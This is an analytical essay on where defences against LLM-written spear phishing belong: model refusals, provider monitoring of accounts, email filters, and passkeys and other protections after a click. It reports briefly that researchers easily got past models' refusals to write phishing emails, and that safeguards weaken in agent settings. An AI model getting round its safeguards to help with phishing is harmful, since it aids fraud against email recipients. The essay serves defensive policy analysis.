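Defenders have several chances to stop a spear phishing email that an LLM helps to write. The model can refuse the request, and the company that runs the model can notice a suspicious account. If the email goes out anyway, the recipient's email system can block it, and other protections can limit the damage after a click. Hazell thought the company and the email system were the most promising places for a defence. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors favour the email system, and point out that Hazell never showed it would fail. They are probably right that most of the effort belongs on the recipient's side, but email filters look weaker than their argument suggests.

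### What did Hazell's critics find missing?

In February 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and 22 co-authors released *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They focused on the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk these models add beyond that of closed models and existing tools such as web search. They adapted a method from computer security into six steps that a study of misuse should cover, then used it to score seven earlier studies, including Hazell's, the only one on spear phishing.

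| Step | Hazell's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Complete | He describes low-skilled attackers who leave the writing to LLMs |
| Existing risk | Partial | He gives examples of costly attacks but no wider estimate of the harm |
| Existing defences | Absent | He hardly discusses how well email services and operating systems stop spear phishing |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Absent | He doesn't examine whether open-weight models help attackers get past those defences |
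| Ease of defence | Partial | He proposes new defences but doesn't ask whether anyone needs them |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Absent | He doesn't consider that existing defences might hold, or that writing might already be cheap without AI |

Six of the seven studies had gaps. Kapoor and colleagues stress that a gap means only that a study doesn't show, on its own, that open-weight models increase the risk to society, not that the study is flawed.

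The criticism about existing defences is fair, and it applies to any kind of model. The marginal-risk score is harsher, because it rests partly on a question Hazell didn't ask. He tested mostly closed models and only one open-weight model. He also wrote that there was little evidence that open-weight models could cause significant harm through large-scale cybercrime, and advised policymakers not to rush to regulate them.

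Later experiments have filled part of the gap. The personalised emails in the Braunschweig experiment all came from open-weight models, and recipients whose information was public clicked them about 1.8 times as often as generic emails. This is evidence of marginal risk compared with older methods, at least once an email reaches the inbox. The experiment doesn't show that open-weight models are worse than closed ones, or whether filters would stop such emails, because the university let them past its own.

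### Can a model recognise a phishing request?

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in March 2024, explains why they would look for defences outside the model. They accept that LLMs can write persuasive phishing emails for a particular person, as their own small tests had found. But the text of such an email can be innocent. A message about an urgent deadline, with a link to click, could come from a real colleague. The harm lies in the web page the attacker links to or the file they attach, neither of which is available to the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

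Hazell agrees with nearly all of this. He expects safeguards inside the model to have a poor Misuse-Use Tradeoff, meaning they would prevent too little misuse to justify the legitimate use they would also prevent.

Heiding and colleagues had a similar experience. Most models refused an explicit request for a phishing email, but the researchers easily got past the refusals, and no model refused to research a target. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may well be harder to get around, but better refusals wouldn't solve the underlying problem.

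Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objected that Narayanan and Kapoor were too sweeping. Cullen thinks that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that it takes careful judgement to decide which. (Narayanan and Kapoor do make exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it.)

Their argument seems right for phishing as long as the model only writes the text. It is weaker if the same model also finds the targets, sends the emails and handles the replies, because it would then have much more of the context that they say it lacks. Heiding and colleagues' tool already automated the research, writing and sending. So far the extra context doesn't seem to have helped, since the models never refused to do the research. Heiding's team suspects this is because safeguards tend to work less well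 when a model acts as an agent, using tools such as a web browser.

### What can a provider see?

A company that offers a model as a service has access to more information than the model does. Readers raised this point under the post announcing Kapoor and colleagues' paper, in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. One reader asked why Hazell's paper didn't count as evidence of marginal risk, since it showed that LLMs help to scale spear phishing. A reply on behalf of Kapoor and colleagues said Hazell hadn't shown that the emails get past spam filters or that open-weight models are riskier than closed ones. It added that developers of closed models might also miss an innocent-looking email.

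A further reply said there was "simply no way" to prevent even a closed model from writing spear phishing emails. The response was that the provider of a closed service doesn't have to rely on the model alone, because it can see all the requests from each account and compare them with other users'.

This is a good objection. Hazell's sample emails to MPs posed as letters from constituents. Any one of them could be genuine, but an account that writes to hundreds of MPs, each time as a different constituent, looks very odd. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call monitoring a notable potential advantage of closed models. They point out that an analyst may have hundreds of requests to examine, and can treat an actual attack as evidence of the user's intent. The threat of losing an account or being prosecuted may also deter some people.

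This kind of monitoring may come too late. Hazell estimated that Claude could write 1,000 emails in under two hours, so a provider that takes a day to notice will probably miss the first campaign, though it may prevent the next. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that there was no reliable evidence of how well monitoring works, because developers disclosed so little.

Most of this doesn't apply to open-weight models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run one privately and train its safeguards away, and the developer can't recall the copies. But people also use open-weight models through hosting services, which can monitor their users much as OpenAI can. Hazell used a LLaMA model this way, through Hugging Face's HuggingChat. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That would cover HuggingChat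 but not a copy on a criminal's own computer.

Hazell's case for structured access depends on the best closed models staying clearly ahead of open-weight ones. For phishing, that lead has to produce enough extra victims for an attacker to accept the risk of monitoring. Suppose a closed model matched the human expert in Braunschweig, with about 24 clicks per 100 emails, while an open-weight model got 10. Heiding and colleagues' assumptions imply that each click is worth $0.82 to $10.74, so an attacker who chose the open-weight model would give up roughly $115 to $1,500 per 1,000 emails.

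Some attackers would take a risk for that, but the open-weight model would still be profitable without it. Even at the lowest value, its 100 clicks would bring in $82, against about $30 for researching and writing the emails. Neither figure includes the cost of delivering the emails or collecting the money. Restricting access to the best models would make this attacker less successful without putting them out of business.

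The gap may matter more for attacks that need a more capable model. Hazell expected AI agents to win a target's trust through conversation before attacking. Narayanan and Kapoor want researchers to test whether models can automate a whole attack, from scanning social media profiles to hiding the traces, so that defenders get early warning. If only closed models can do these things well, monitoring by their providers is useful for a time.

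### How well do filters work?

Email systems can check things that the model has no access to. Narayanan and Kapoor consider email scanners and blacklists of malicious web addresses the best defences against phishing emails, whether a person or an LLM wrote them. *Profiler* (2022), a paper on phishing detection, describes how Gmail compares links with ones that Google has already flagged, checks for malicious attachments and identifies unauthenticated emails. The paper puts Gmail's accuracy at blocking spam and phishing at 99.9%.

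That figure is a poor guide to how well filters stop spear phishing. If spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails, as Barracuda Networks estimated, a filter could miss all of it and still block 99.9% of phishing emails. Blacklists also work best against mass campaigns, where one report of a bad link can protect thousands of others.

In *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025), Chidimma Opara, Paolo Modesti and Lewis Golightly tested three email services' filters on 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o. According to Teesside University's blog post about the study, Yahoo blocked 90% of them, Gmail 14% and Outlook 4%.

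Yahoo also flagged 58% to 66% of legitimate AI-written emails as spam, so it was only about one and a half times as likely to block a phishing email as a legitimate one. Outlook let through all the legitimate emails and nearly all the phishing.

These results are worrying, but they come from a small test with a single model. They also cover only AI-written phishing, so they can't show whether the filters would have done any better against emails written by human attackers, a comparison the marginal-risk framework requires. Researchers don't normally link to pages that steal passwords, so a link scanner may have less to detect in tests like this than in a real attack.

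Opara and colleagues also trained software to detect the phishing emails from their writing style, using features such as the number of commands and the density of clauses. The best version was 96% accurate. But to the extent that it relies on signs of AI writing, it will become less useful as more people write ordinary emails with LLMs.

Heiding and colleagues tried the kind of defence Hazell proposed, an LLM that reads incoming mail. They gave two models the sender's address, subject and text of 381 emails and asked how suspicious each email was.

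| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| AI emails from the experiment with volunteers (51) | 100% caught | 15% caught |
| Emails by human experts (9) | 100% caught | 55% caught |
| Ordinary phishing from online databases (53) | 81% caught | 69% caught |
| Legitimate emails (18) | No false alarms | 11% false alarms |

The other 250 were AI-written phishing emails to invented people. Claude caught all of these, which brought its overall detection rate to 97.25%. GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of all the phishing emails. Both models were available at the same time, so the protection an organisation got from buying "AI-based email defence" could have depended heavily on which model it used.

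Claude's result is promising, but 301 of the 363 phishing emails were AI-written from similar instructions, so they may have been much alike. Claude's reasons for suspicion often included the sender's address, and the researchers had sent their emails from their own domain. A message from a colleague's hijacked account wouldn't have a suspicious address. Hazell's idea of comparing a message with earlier ones from the same contact might help detect it, but the experiment didn't test this.

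The biggest uncertainty is about false alarms. There were none in 18 legitimate emails, but the true rate could still be as high as about 18%, and even a much lower rate would be a problem. Suppose one email in 1,000 is spear phishing, and a filter catches 97% of those but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate emails. It would flag about ten legitimate emails for every attack it caught. A false alarm rate of about 0.1% would reduce that to about one. To be confident the rate was that low, researchers would need to test roughly 3,000 legitimate emails without a false alarm.

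How well a model detects phishing may also depend on how it is asked. In a smaller test of five models, Heiding and colleagues found that models caught more phishing when asked directly whether an email was suspicious than when asked its intention. They write that the direct question didn't increase false alarms, but they also report that one model, Mistral, raised a great many when asked this way.

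Still, a filter doesn't have to be very good to prevent more clicks than refusals could. Suppose that model-level safeguards worked perfectly, there were no open-weight models, and attackers went back to generic emails. Based on the results for Braunschweig staff with public information, the click rate would fall from 10.4% to 5.9%, a reduction of 43%. A filter that blocked 43% of every kind of phishing email would prevent as many clicks. Yahoo was well above that level in the Teesside test, but Gmail and Outlook were well below it, so relying on filters would partly depend on improving them.

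Some fraudulent emails also contain no links to scan. In business email compromise, a scammer may simply email someone asking them to pay an invoice into a new bank account. The model that writes the email has no way to detect that the account belongs to a thief, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against relying on the model still holds. But blacklists of web addresses don't help either. Losses reported to the FBI from this kind of fraud in 2025 were about 14 times those from phishing and spoofing.

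### What can still help after a click?

Other defences can still prevent a theft after someone clicks a phishing link. Kapoor and colleagues mention that operating systems detect malware from the internet and warn users about it. Many accounts also have multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a code from an app.

Codes are not a complete defence. Krebs on Security (2026) reports on a criminal service that relays a victim's login to the real site in real time, so the attacker gets into the account even though the authentication worked as designed. Troy Hunt, a well-known security expert, fell for a similar attack in 2025 and blamed his mistake largely on tiredness. Willison (2025) explains that Hunt's Mailchimp account required a code from an app, but the fake site asked for the code too and passed it on at once.

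Passkeys are much harder to steal this way. A passkey is a cryptographic key that works only on the site the user created it for, so a convincing imitation at another address can't use it. It gives the same protection however persuasive the email is, so it is a particularly good defence against the threat Hazell describes. The site has to support passkeys, though, and Mailchimp didn't at the time.

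A passkey can't prevent an employee from paying a fraudulent invoice. To prevent that, organisations need staff to confirm new bank details through another channel, such as by calling a number they already have. The LLMs in Heiding and colleagues' smaller test gave similar advice when the researchers asked how to answer suspicious emails.

The cost of these defences falls mostly on people who had no part in building the models, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They think AI developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of misuse, since developers profit from legitimate use, but they know of no legal way to make them pay.
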